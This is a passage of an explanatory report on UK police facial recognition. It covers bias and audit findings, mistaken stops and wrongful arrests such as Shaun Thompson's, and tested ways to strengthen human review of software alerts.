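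The dispute in Essex was about correct alerts. The Cambridge researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than participants from other ethnic groups, and more likely to identify men than women. The National Physical Laboratory's results were similar at a threshold of 55, with 94% of Black men and 86% of white men identified, but the differences between groups were not significant. Such a gap means that white people on a watchlist are more likely to pass undetected. It does not show that innocent Black people face more false alerts, although a system could have both faults.

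Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) says the force does not normally collect demographic data on its watchlists because it selects people on the basis of crime data and intelligence. The force still needs demographic data to tell whether an imbalance in its alerts comes from the software or the watchlist. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls for routine checks for bias from the technology's design, its training data and the composition of watchlists.

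No published total shows whether reviewers reduce or increase an ethnic imbalance in false alerts. To find out, a force would have to record the ethnicity of everyone it falsely flagged and compare the people reviewers cleared with the people officers stopped.

### What the regulator's auditors examined

The ICO has audited police facial recognition since 2025. Its auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. They rated forces on how well their procedures met data protection law, so a good rating does not mean operators can tell two faces apart.

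The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) gave South Wales Police the top rating, "high" assurance, for live use. The ICO made six recommendations on live use and asked the force to document consistently how long it keeps data. The auditors praised the forces for assessing every retrospective search afterwards and reporting the statistics to oversight meetings. They listed no equivalent strength for live use. The summary concentrates on exceptions, so South Wales Police may also make such checks on live use, but the rating doesn't confirm that anyone tracks how often operators reject an alert.

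Essex, Greater Manchester and West Yorkshire received the lower rating of "reasonable" for live use. Essex had paused its deployments before the audit, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the ICO's recommendations include comprehensive logging of facial recognition use, standards for image quality and regular accuracy checks. Logging would help most here if it included the reviewer's decision, the reason and the eventual outcome, but an auditor could accept a log that records only when and where police used the cameras.

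In August 2026 the regulator, the ICO, brought together its first five audits in *Facial recognition in policing*. It listed staff training, clear roles, record-keeping and accuracy checks among the matters needing urgent attention. Forces fully accepted 93 of its 107 recommendations and partly accepted the other 14. The recommendations covered both live and retrospective use, and compliance was generally better for live use.

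The audit of the Metropolitan Police that followed in the autumn rated the force "reasonable" for live use and made 11 recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The auditors found that the force did not refresh its LFR training or officially record who had completed it. In April the force had described review by trained officers as a crucial safeguard. Without official completion records, it would find it hard to prove that only trained officers were reviewing alerts, though the audit does not show that untrained officers were doing so.

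New legislation may lead to better statistics. The government plans a law and an independent body that could pause deployments and would be consulted on a code of practice. It also intends to require independent test evidence that the technology does not discriminate. A coalition of 12 civil liberties groups wants forces to publish matches, arrests, convictions, wrongful identifications and demographic outcomes. Publishing those figures would reveal more mistakes, but a force could publish all of them without separating the false alerts that reviewers stopped from those that officers discovered on the street.

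## Reported failures of the check, and what officers understand

Individual cases can show what police totals leave out, such as when officers began to doubt a match and what they did next. The best documented recent case in Britain is Shaun Thompson's. He is one of the two claimants in the High Court challenge to the Metropolitan Police.

### A man matched with his brother

On 23 February 2024, Thompson walked past an LFR deployment near London Bridge station on his way home from a shift with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that works with young people in areas affected by violence. The software matched him with a watchlist photograph of his brother, and officers stopped him. According to Holgate and Farbey, a court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breach of bail, after an allegation that he had caused grievous bodily harm to Thompson.

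The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. They ended the encounter after checking the Police National Computer, a national database of police records, for information about his brother. Thompson also showed them a copy of his passport photograph on his phone, which confirmed who he was.

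In *Facial recognition cameras mistook me for a wanted man* (The Independent, 2025), Thompson describes feeling a nudge on the shoulder and someone taking his elbow, then turning to find six or seven officers. One said they believed he was a wanted man. When he asked what for, they said they were there to find out. An officer compared his face with a photograph on a handheld device, and the group seemed unsure. The man in the photograph had small plaits, whereas Thompson has locs.

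He told the BBC that officers let him go after about 30 minutes (*'Facial recognition tech mistook me for wanted man'*). A press report copied in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, gives the time as 20 minutes. Both times are far longer than the five minutes or less that the Metropolitan Police reported for more recent mistaken stops.

The police account is less detailed. Neither side disputes that the alert was wrong or that the brothers' resemblance caused it. The judgment's summary of the evidence states only that officers spoke to Thompson and stopped after looking at the records. It contains no explanation from the officers of why they continued once they had doubts. Because the force settled that part of the claim, no court tested his account against theirs.

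One could defend the officers on the grounds that they had a warrant for a man accused of serious violence, and the person in front of them looked very much like him. If they had let him go because his hairstyle was different and been wrong, they would have released someone a court wanted arrested.

### Doubt that did not end the stop

A human check relies on reviewers rejecting matches they doubt, but Thompson's case shows that this may achieve little once officers have approached someone. The officers no longer had to decide whether two pictures matched, because they could ask him to prove that he was someone else. He did so with a passport photograph on his phone. Without it, he might have had to choose between giving his fingerprints and being arrested.

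Under the Metropolitan Police's current policy, adopted after the stop, officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for detention. An alert they doubt is weaker still, so on a strict reading they should let the person leave unless they have found other grounds. But officers should also make enough further enquiries to satisfy themselves of their grounds, and an officer with doubts could treat that as a reason to keep asking questions. The passages that Holgate and Farbey quote don't cover what an officer should do after starting to doubt the match halfway through a conversation.

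The judgment doesn't record how long anyone looked at the alert before officers approached Thompson, so a hurried first comparison may have caused the stop. Lack of time is less likely to explain what happened over the next 20 or 30 minutes, when the officers could see his face directly, compare it with the photograph and consult police records.

### Why a brother is hard to reject

A false alert triggered by a sibling of someone on the watchlist may be the hardest kind for a reviewer to catch. The software gives a high score because the two faces are alike, and the reviewer then sees the same likeness. The reviewer's agreement therefore adds little evidence that the match is correct.

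It is unclear whether the force's present settings would have prevented the alert, because the judgment does not give Thompson's score. The threshold was 0.6 at the time. The force raised it to 0.62 on 11 July 2024 and to 0.64 two weeks later. The identical twins in Mansfield's test scored well above all three thresholds, but ordinary brothers usually look less alike than identical twins. None of the experiments described earlier measured how often people or software confuse brothers.

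The only visible difference Thompson mentions, hair, was weak evidence against the match, because hair changes and a watchlist photograph may be years old. It gave the officers reason to doubt the match but not to rule it out. A mole or the shape of an ear would have been better evidence, if the photograph was sharp enough to show it.

Police records helped to settle the question. The officers might have been just as unsure after a longer look at the faces, but a record showing that the wanted man had a brother of similar age would have suggested an explanation at once. An operator in a van could in principle check for such a record before sending anyone, but would first have to suspect that the passer-by was a relative.

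The same person can also trigger false alerts repeatedly. Thompson may set off an alert whenever he passes the cameras for as long as his brother is on the list, so the force's low average rate of false alerts does not measure his own risk. He told the court that he is scared of being wrongly identified again.

### Other live cases

Few other live cases are described in as much detail, apart from the mistaken stops that Fussey and Murray observed in 2018 and 2019. Thompson writes that police wrongly stopped a friend in a similar way, over an old charge that should no longer have been on record. If an LFR alert prompted that stop, the system may have correctly matched the friend's face to an outdated watchlist entry. Comparing the faces would not reveal that error. However, Thompson gives no date or place, so the story is weak evidence.

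Some disputed stops at LFR deployments involve no alert. Silkie Carlo told the High Court that she had seen officers stop people for covering their faces, most recently near London Bridge in February 2024. An officer there accepted that people were entitled to cover their faces but called it "suspicious activity". The judges refused to admit her statement because they considered it irrelevant to the legal question. If her account is accurate, a person can be stopped because of the cameras without a reviewer judging a match, and the stop will not count as a false alert.

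Press reports from 2025 described live alerts in New Orleans that went directly to officers' phones. If nobody else checked them first, the officer on the street was the only reviewer. At Romford, operators in the van had the chance to reject a match.

### Wrongful arrests with time to spare

Retrospective searches can help separate mistakes caused by lack of time from mistakes with other causes, because the reviewer doesn't have to decide before the person walks away. Police in the United Kingdom request more than 300,000 of these searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

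Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old from Southampton, at home over a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. The New Statesman, a British magazine, reports that Thames Valley Police's software had matched him with CCTV footage of another man of South Asian heritage. Choudhury said he had never been to Milton Keynes. Police held him for nine hours, according to Big Brother Watch.

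Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective who founded the Met's super-recogniser unit, told the magazine that Thames Valley Police had about 40 trained super-recognisers and consulted none of them before the arrest. He blames laziness and an unwillingness to question the technology. Neville trains those officers, so he has a professional interest in their use, and the article includes no response from Thames Valley Police about the arrest. If he is right, the force had the time and the skilled people to make a better comparison but used neither.

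Big Brother Watch also mentions a roofer in Harlesden, north-west London, whom the authorities took to court after a wrong match. Its statement gives no further details, but a case normally reaches court only after several people have had a chance to question the evidence.

These cases show that lack of time can't be the only cause of failed reviews. An investigator with a stored image can look again the next day, ask a specialist or check where the suspect was. None of these options helps if the investigator thinks the software has already identified the suspect.

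### What investigators think a match proves

HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and published its findings in November. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the report as finding that some investigators did not know that facial recognition results were "intelligence rather than evidence".

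Police use intelligence to decide where to look, but evidence of identification has to meet legal standards before a court can rely on it. The distinction also affects arrests, because a match can contribute to an officer's suspicion, but police rules require further enquiries before enforcement action. An officer who believes the match already proves identity has no obvious reason to make those enquiries.

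The inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action as a result. Experienced investigators generally understood the technology's limits, but understanding was weaker among some of the less experienced, according to HMICFRS's press release on the inspection, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* (2026). Biometric Update reports that these less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches, so those who understood matches least may have handled a large share of them.

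Big Brother Watch describes the findings more strongly, saying in its summary that some officers treated "probability scoring as entirely accurate". That goes beyond the passages LBC quotes, because an officer can misunderstand the legal status of a match without thinking the software never makes mistakes. The campaign group also wrongly calls the score a probability, as NEC's trainers did in South Wales.

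Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the Police National Database for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that matches are leads and that investigators must carry out further checks before acting. She said police were already working on training, supervision and monitoring. The inspectors described the same rule but found that some investigators did not know or follow it.

A Home Office survey published at about the same time gives an idea of how common the misunderstanding is. It covered 779 users of the Police National Database, the system for national searches. Biometric Update reports two results:

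- Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.
- About a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification. It does not.

The second result is worrying because people generally need training and a licence to search this database. The inspectors found that what guidance and training existed was aimed mostly at these operators, so investigators who only receive the results may know less. However, "wrong or unsure" combines people who are unsure, and may ask a colleague, with people who are confidently wrong and probably won't.

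Only 13% of eligible users answered, which implies that about 6,000 were eligible. The margin of error would be about three percentage points if the respondents were a random sample, but they may not have been. Users interested in the technology may have been more likely to reply, in which case misunderstanding could be more common than the survey suggests. Users worried about their lack of training may also have been more likely to reply, which would make the figures overstate the problem. Not recalling any training in the past year also doesn't mean that a user has never had any.

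Forces might catch such misunderstandings by auditing past searches, and they are required to examine 1% of their records. Only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales could show that they had done so, according to National Police Chiefs' Council figures reported by LBC. Two of the 12 had audited the correct number and 10 had audited more. Of the rest, seven had not appointed an auditor, two had an auditor who could not access the database, and 22 had sent in no return or an incomplete one.

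Police leaders have relied on human review to catch more of the software's errors. In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory found that the algorithm behind the national database produced more false matches for some demographic groups at the threshold in use. A higher threshold reduced both false and correct matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables of the increase in November 2024, then lowered the threshold later that month after feedback from police. A lower threshold leaves more false matches for people to reject. Ben Green warned of something similar when he argued that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt poor tools.

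### How far this applies to live alerts

HMICFRS examined only retrospective searches, so its findings do not show that LFR operators misunderstand their alerts. LFR teams are briefed before each deployment, and a small group of operators may be easier to train than thousands of database users. No comparable survey of LFR operators appears to have been published since the Cardiff researchers questioned 31 of them after the 2017 Champions League final.

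Retrospective review is also harder in one respect, because it can search far more images and is therefore more likely to find a stranger who looks almost identical. The Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to a briefing summarised by Russell Webster, who runs a website on drugs and crime. That is roughly a thousand times the size of London's live watchlists, which Holgate and Farbey report averaged about 15,500 people between September 2024 and May 2025. CCTV stills of a crime may also be poorer than video from a camera that police have placed for facial recognition. Even with all day to look, an investigator may still misjudge pairs that an LFR operator would rarely see.

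Reviewers who have more time do not always use it. Kathryn Stone, the inspector responsible for the report, notes that officers no longer compare images manually and can get results in seconds. If an investigator accepts such a result after a glance, the review takes no longer than that of a live alert. The students Fysh and Bindemann tested answered after about three seconds when they had eight.

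The retrospective failures make it unlikely that extra time alone would be enough for an LFR operator, though for these reasons they don't prove it would be useless. An investigator who mistakes a match for proof misunderstands what a match means, and extra seconds would not correct the same belief in an engagement officer.

### What reported cases leave out

Reported cases cannot show how often reviews fail. Carlo, who monitors deployments for Big Brother Watch, was present when police stopped Thompson, and she later brought the court case with him. If officers briefly stop someone and let them go with no campaigner nearby, that person may never complain and may not know that software prompted the stop.

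The number of searches or alerts behind each case is also missing. HMICFRS found a "small number" of cases of excessive reliance, but the press accounts don't give the number of files inspectors checked. At an invented rate of one wrongful arrest per 10,000 requests, the 300,000 annual requests would lead to 30 wrongful arrests a year, but the real rate could be much higher or lower. Forces did not have enough management information to judge how well they used the technology, and inspectors could not establish with certainty whether algorithmic bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

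Conditions may also have changed since the reported cases. Police stopped Thompson when the threshold was lower. By the force's count, none of the 453 alerts between the start of the new policy and the end of 2024 was false.

When an operator rejects a false alert, no news report or court case follows, because the passer-by doesn't know there was an alert.

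## Tests of ways to strengthen the review

There is little public record of rejected alerts, so most of the evidence on how to help operators reject more wrong matches comes from experiments. None of the experiments described below took place during a live deployment, and several involved only volunteers in a laboratory.

| Proposed change | Evidence so far | Extra time during an alert |
|---|---|---|
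| Choosing reviewers by measured ability | Tests of Berlin police officers with real police images | None |
| Short general training courses | Tests of genuine trainees and volunteers | None |
| Training on ears and facial marks | Laboratory only | Not measured |
| Two independent reviewers | Laboratory only | Little, if both look at once |
| Averaging human and machine ratings | Laboratory only | Little, for entering a rating |
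| Changing what the reviewer sees, or when | Laboratory only | Little |
| Choosing algorithms whose errors people can spot | Laboratory only | None |
| No approach before the decision | Observation of the London trials | Several seconds |

### Choosing reviewers by test

A force can test officers' face recognition before assigning them to review alerts. In *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) studied volunteers from the Berlin Police, a force of about 18,000 officers. The volunteers took three laboratory tests and five tests built from real police material, and 270 people finished all eight. Of these, 68 qualified as super-recognisers on the laboratory tests.

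The super-recognisers outscored the other officers on every police test, by 0.42 to 1.34 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average super-recogniser beat about 66% of the other officers on the test with the smallest gap and 91% on the test with the largest. The other officers had also volunteered for a long series of face tests, so they may have been better than a typical colleague.

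The laboratory tests were less useful for picking out individual officers who would do well with police material. A force should therefore test candidates on images like those in its own alerts. Officers in the Berlin tests also had to find a face among several, whereas an LFR operator judges one pair. Ramon and Vowels note that hardly anyone has studied how super-recognisers perform with help from software. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* raises the possibility that expectations influence super-recognisers' judgements of faces, which would matter if they had just read why someone was wanted.

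Asking officers whether they are good with faces is a poor substitute for testing them. In Carragher and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence in their own ability was not significantly related to their accuracy. Mueller and colleagues found only a weak relationship, even when people estimated their score on a test they had just taken.

Testing candidates without showing them the software's answers is not enough either. In Carragher and colleagues' study, the 74 people who equalled or beat the system had averaged 85.7% without help, compared with 79.2% for everyone else. But the 15 who made no mistakes with help had averaged 86.2% without it, barely above the 85.1% of those who only equalled the system. To find people who catch the software's errors, a force would have to show candidates its answers, including wrong ones.

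### Training that helps and training that doesn't

*Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019) evaluated the kind of short course that government agencies worldwide routinely use. The courses followed accepted guidelines, but accuracy did not improve significantly in six before-and-after comparisons of online and half-day courses, involving 132 novices and 204 genuine trainees. There was strong statistical evidence that the courses had no effect. The evaluation found some evidence of improvement, but not from these short courses.

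A narrower kind of training looks more promising. In *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, forensic examiners rated how alike 11 features were in pairs of faces, and researchers checked which ratings best predicted the right answer. Ears and facial marks, such as scars, moles and freckles, were the best predictors, and novices had undervalued both. Novices who learned to compare these features became 6% more accurate, which closed almost half the gap with examiners.

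An operator might have time to check two features, ears and moles. In the London trials, moles would have ruled out the man an operator chased through Soho. But hair or a hat can hide the ears, and moles can't be seen when there are only 20 pixels between the eyes.

Rating every facial feature is less suitable. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* cites an experiment in which people rated all 11 features before they decided. They became more accurate on pairs showing the same person but not on pairs showing different people, so an operator who did this might miss fewer suspects without preventing any more wrongful stops. At two seconds a feature, the ratings would also take 22 seconds, and a passer-by would walk about 31 metres in that time.

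Training can still correct false beliefs. For example, NEC's trainers gave Welsh operators the idea that the similarity score is a probability. Correcting that belief is a different aim from making someone better at telling faces apart, and a short briefing may be enough.

### Two people who judge separately

Phillips and colleagues used answers from two earlier face-matching tests to measure how much a second person's judgement improves accuracy. Participants had worked alone, rating each pair of faces on a scale from certain that they showed the same person to certain that they showed different people. The researchers then averaged two people's ratings. Like Towler and colleagues, they measured accuracy on a scale where guessing gives 50%.

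In a test of 20 difficult face pairs, 184 people averaged 79.6% individually and 87.4% with randomly chosen partners. The average rose to 96.1% when the researchers chose the partnerships that would give the best overall result. That figure overstates how well partners would do on new faces, because the researchers chose the partnerships using the same answers they then scored. The gain was largest when partners were about equally good. If one was much better than the other, averaging their answers could produce a worse result than the better partner alone.

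How a force combines two opinions matters as much as having them. Suppose again that 72 of every 100 alerts are correct, and that each reviewer is as accurate as Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers at the strictest setting. If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the results are:

| Arrangement | Correct alerts accepted (of 72) | False alerts accepted (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 48 | 6 |
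| Two reviewers, and both must accept | 32 | 1 |
| Two reviewers, with their ratings averaged | 48 | 3 |

Letting either reviewer veto a match prevents the most wrongful stops, but officers then miss 16 more people they are looking for. Averaging the two reviewers' confidence halves wrongful stops without those extra misses, because one reviewer's strong certainty can outweigh the other's mild doubt.

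The real gain would be smaller because people tend to find the same faces confusing. Mueller and colleagues compared separate groups' average ratings of the same pairs and found a correlation of about 0.9. Two individuals would agree less than two group averages do, but their mistakes would still overlap.

A second opinion is worth less if the second reviewer already knows the first reviewer's decision. If both had to accept a match, two reviewers who performed like Howard and colleagues' volunteers would let through about 36 of every 1,000 false alerts when working separately, and about 48 if the second saw that the first had answered "same". The difference could be larger in practice, since at Romford engagement officers never rejected a match that the operators had accepted.

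Discussion between reviewers can also help. Phillips and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairs who discussed the faces gained about as much as pairs whose separate ratings were averaged. It would be sensible for each reviewer to record a rating before discussing any disagreement.

Hua and colleagues report that people typically take five or six seconds to compare two faces when nobody hurries them. Two reviewers looking at the same time would therefore need about as long as one. If they looked in turn, they would need 10 to 12 seconds, during which the person flagged would walk 14 to 17 metres. The main drawback is that every deployment would need another qualified person. A remote reviewer could cover several sites if alerts are infrequent, though two alerts might then arrive at once.

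### Averaging a person's rating with the machine's

A person's judgment can also be combined with a machine's score instead of another person's judgment. In Phillips and colleagues' main test, 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students, looked at each of 84 pairs of faces for 30 seconds and rated them. A face recognition network from 2015 scored the same pairs, and the researchers averaged its rescaled scores with each person's ratings.

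| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 94.7% | – |
| Machine averaged with every person | 96.2% | 87.4% |
| Machine averaged only with people of similar accuracy, and used alone otherwise | 96.9% | 94.7% |

Most people were less accurate than the machine, but many still improved its results. A person could do so while scoring as low as 85.5%, which was 9.2 percentage points below the machine. Below that, including the person usually made the result worse. For 18 of the 73 people, the average of their judgments and the machine's was less accurate than the machine alone.

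In a second test, with 184 people and a network from 2017, the machine scored 95.8% alone but averaged only 94.4% when the researchers combined it with each person. Including only people whose scores were within 18.8 points of the machine's raised the average to 97.5%. The researchers chose both cut-offs by looking for the best result in the same data, so a force that used them on new faces should expect a smaller gain.

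A less accurate person can help because the two ratings may go wrong on different faces. In this invented example, ratings run from −3 (certainly different) to +3 (certainly the same), and the combined answer is "same" if the average is above zero:

| Pair of faces | Machine | Person | Average | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strangers, person judges alone | +1.5 | −2 | −0.25 | Different, correct |
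| One man with and without glasses, person judges alone | +3 | −1 | +1 | Same, correct |
| Two strangers, person is fooled by the same resemblance | +1.5 | +1 | +1.25 | Same, wrong |
| Two strangers, person has seen the machine's answer | +1.5 | −1 | +0.25 | Same, wrong |

In the first two rows, the machine and the person each make one mistake and the average makes none. In the third, both make the same mistake, so averaging can't correct it. In the last row, the person still thinks the faces are different but is one step less certain after seeing the machine's answer. That is enough to change the result, because the machine's answer now affects the average both directly and through the person's rating.

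How often people and machines make different errors in practice is uncertain. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between people's similarity ratings and the machine's scores for pairs showing the same person, so the two only partly agree. The correlation for pairs showing different people was 0.43, but there were only 16 such pairs. Fysh and Bindemann point out that an earlier study achieved near-perfect accuracy by combining independent human and machine judgements, whereas working operators normally check a result the machine has already produced.

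This would be technically simple to apply to LFR. The operator would enter a rating, and the software would combine it with the similarity score to determine whether officers should act. The operator would then need to be more confident that the faces match for an alert just above the threshold than for one far above it.

Modern software is much more accurate than the networks in these tests, so fewer people would be accurate enough to improve its results. If a machine scored 99.9% on Phillips and colleagues' measure, a human partner could add at most 0.1 points. But operators see only pairs above the threshold, which include the software's remaining false matches, and in the laboratory, untrained volunteers rejected about four in five such matches. A person may therefore contribute more to live alerts than an overall accuracy score suggests.

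The other difficulty is accountability. A very high machine score could outweigh the judgment of an officer who was fairly sure that the faces were different, which would contradict the promise that a human decides. A force could avoid this by using the combined score only to rule out an approach, never to require one. The researchers left the decision to the machine when a person was too inaccurate, but a force would have to find a better reviewer instead.

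### What the reviewer sees, and when

Mueller and colleagues found that people who saw only verdicts leaned further towards "match". This is evidence against simply replacing the similarity score with a verdict to keep reviewers independent.

In an experiment simulating searches of stored images, Naser and colleagues had 180 untrained people look for faces in lists of 50. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw similarity percentages, people who saw them but were told to ignore them, and people who saw none. Each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. When the faces appeared one at a time, people told to ignore the percentages made about 47 side-by-side comparisons over the whole task, compared with about 27 in the other two groups. They were no more accurate, and an LFR operator would not have time for the extra comparisons.

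A police force could also ask for the reviewer's judgement before showing the machine's. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment answered first but still gave up many correct answers when the system contradicted them. No comparison group saw the machine's answer first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped. A first answer is most useful if the force records it and counts it, for example by averaging it with the machine's score, instead of letting the reviewer replace it.

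With a live alert, however, the reviewer knows that the system has found a match before seeing any score, because only matches reach the screen. To hide this, the system would have to mix in decoys, which are pairs of images known to show different people. Alerts are often so rare that doubling the number of pairs would add little work. The decoys should come from consenting volunteers, because using passers-by who had not triggered an alert would require the force to keep images that it currently deletes immediately.

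A force could also choose software whose mistakes people find easier to spot, since reviewers accepted some algorithms' false matches much more often than others'. But the evidence is too thin to rank suppliers. Edakoth and colleagues used only three false matches per algorithm at each security setting, so one unusually close pair could have a large effect on an algorithm's result. The algorithms also differed significantly at the loosest and strictest settings but not at the middle one. Edakoth and colleagues note that current testing standards for biometric software do not cover how people and software perform together, so a police force would probably have to commission its own test.

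### Rules for acting on a match

A rule could allow engagement officers to follow a person but not approach or speak to them until the operator had completed the review and approved the stop. In the London trials, this rule would have prevented the stop of the schoolboy at Romford, but it would also have let one wanted person there get away.

At an ordinary walking pace, a review of six seconds also costs about eight metres, which matters most in a dense crowd.

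Another rule would require officers to let a person go if they doubt the match, both before approaching and during a stop. Officers continued to stop Shaun Thompson although they doubted the match, so a rule covering only the decision to approach would not have helped him once they had approached.

Hua and colleagues' results give some idea of what such a rule would achieve. Before people saw the system's answer, they were right 57% of the time when they said they were guessing, 63% when they chose "probably", and 74% when they chose "definitely". Acting only on definite answers would remove many of the weaker judgements. But only about a third of first answers were definite, so officers would let many wanted people go. About a quarter of the definite answers were also wrong. The pairs were deliberately difficult, and the figures combine "same" and "different" answers, so they show the direction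 of the trade-off better than its size.

A log of every rejected alert would make mistakes easier to find later, though it would not prevent them at the time. Each entry should include both images, the score, the time from alert to decision, the reviewer's rating and the reason for the rejection, such as "different ears" or "person lost in crowd". The operator can choose the reason from a short list after the decision, so the log need not delay an approach.

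A skilled examiner could review a sample of the image pairs that operators rejected, with no time limit and without knowing the operator's answer. This would only estimate how many correct matches operators dismiss, because nobody would have confirmed who the people were. The force would also have to keep images of passers-by who were probably not on the watchlist, so it should set a short deadline for deleting them.

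### Planting false alerts

If a force planted false alerts, it would know for certain that those matches were wrong, which it can't learn from a log. Forces already test the software by putting staff volunteers on what the College of Policing calls a "Blue Watchlist". That test ends with the alert, but a force could also record whether the operator accepted the match, and learn how often operators reject correct ones.

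To test whether operators approve false matches, supervisors would put a photograph of a volunteer's lookalike on the watchlist, with the lookalike's consent, and send the volunteer past the camera. The operator should reject the match. If the operator approves it, the engagement officer can still catch the mistake, and the only person officers might wrongly stop is a volunteer. It is unclear whether any British force does this.

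Reviewers must not know the volunteers, because recognising a colleague is far easier than matching a stranger. Forces could exchange staff to avoid this. The volunteers' entries must also look like any others on the screen. Finding lookalikes is harder, because at the false alert rate in the National Physical Laboratory's Corsight test, 200 randomly chosen volunteers would probably trigger no alerts. Supervisors could recruit siblings, or search a large collection of consenting volunteers' photographs for close matches. They could also send a prepared pair of images straight to the operator's screen, which would be cheaper but would not test the officer on the street.

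If a force planted 100 false alerts and its reviewers rejected 80, it could conclude that their long-run rejection rate was probably between 71% and 87%. That estimate would be much more precise than one based on the 10 false alerts the Metropolitan Police reported in a year. But assessing each operator separately would take many more tests, and every test occupies people who might be needed for a real alert.

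Planting false alerts would also make them less rare, though probably not enough to change reviewers' habits. Adding 100 planted false alerts to London's roughly 2,000 alerts a year would raise the share that are false from about 0.5% to 5%. A reviewer who could tell faces apart as well as Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers at the strictest setting, and who aimed only to be right as often as possible, would still accept about 96% of the false ones. Feedback might do more, because supervisors know the right answer to a planted alert and can tell the operator within minutes whether a rejection was correct. Operators otherwise almost never find out.
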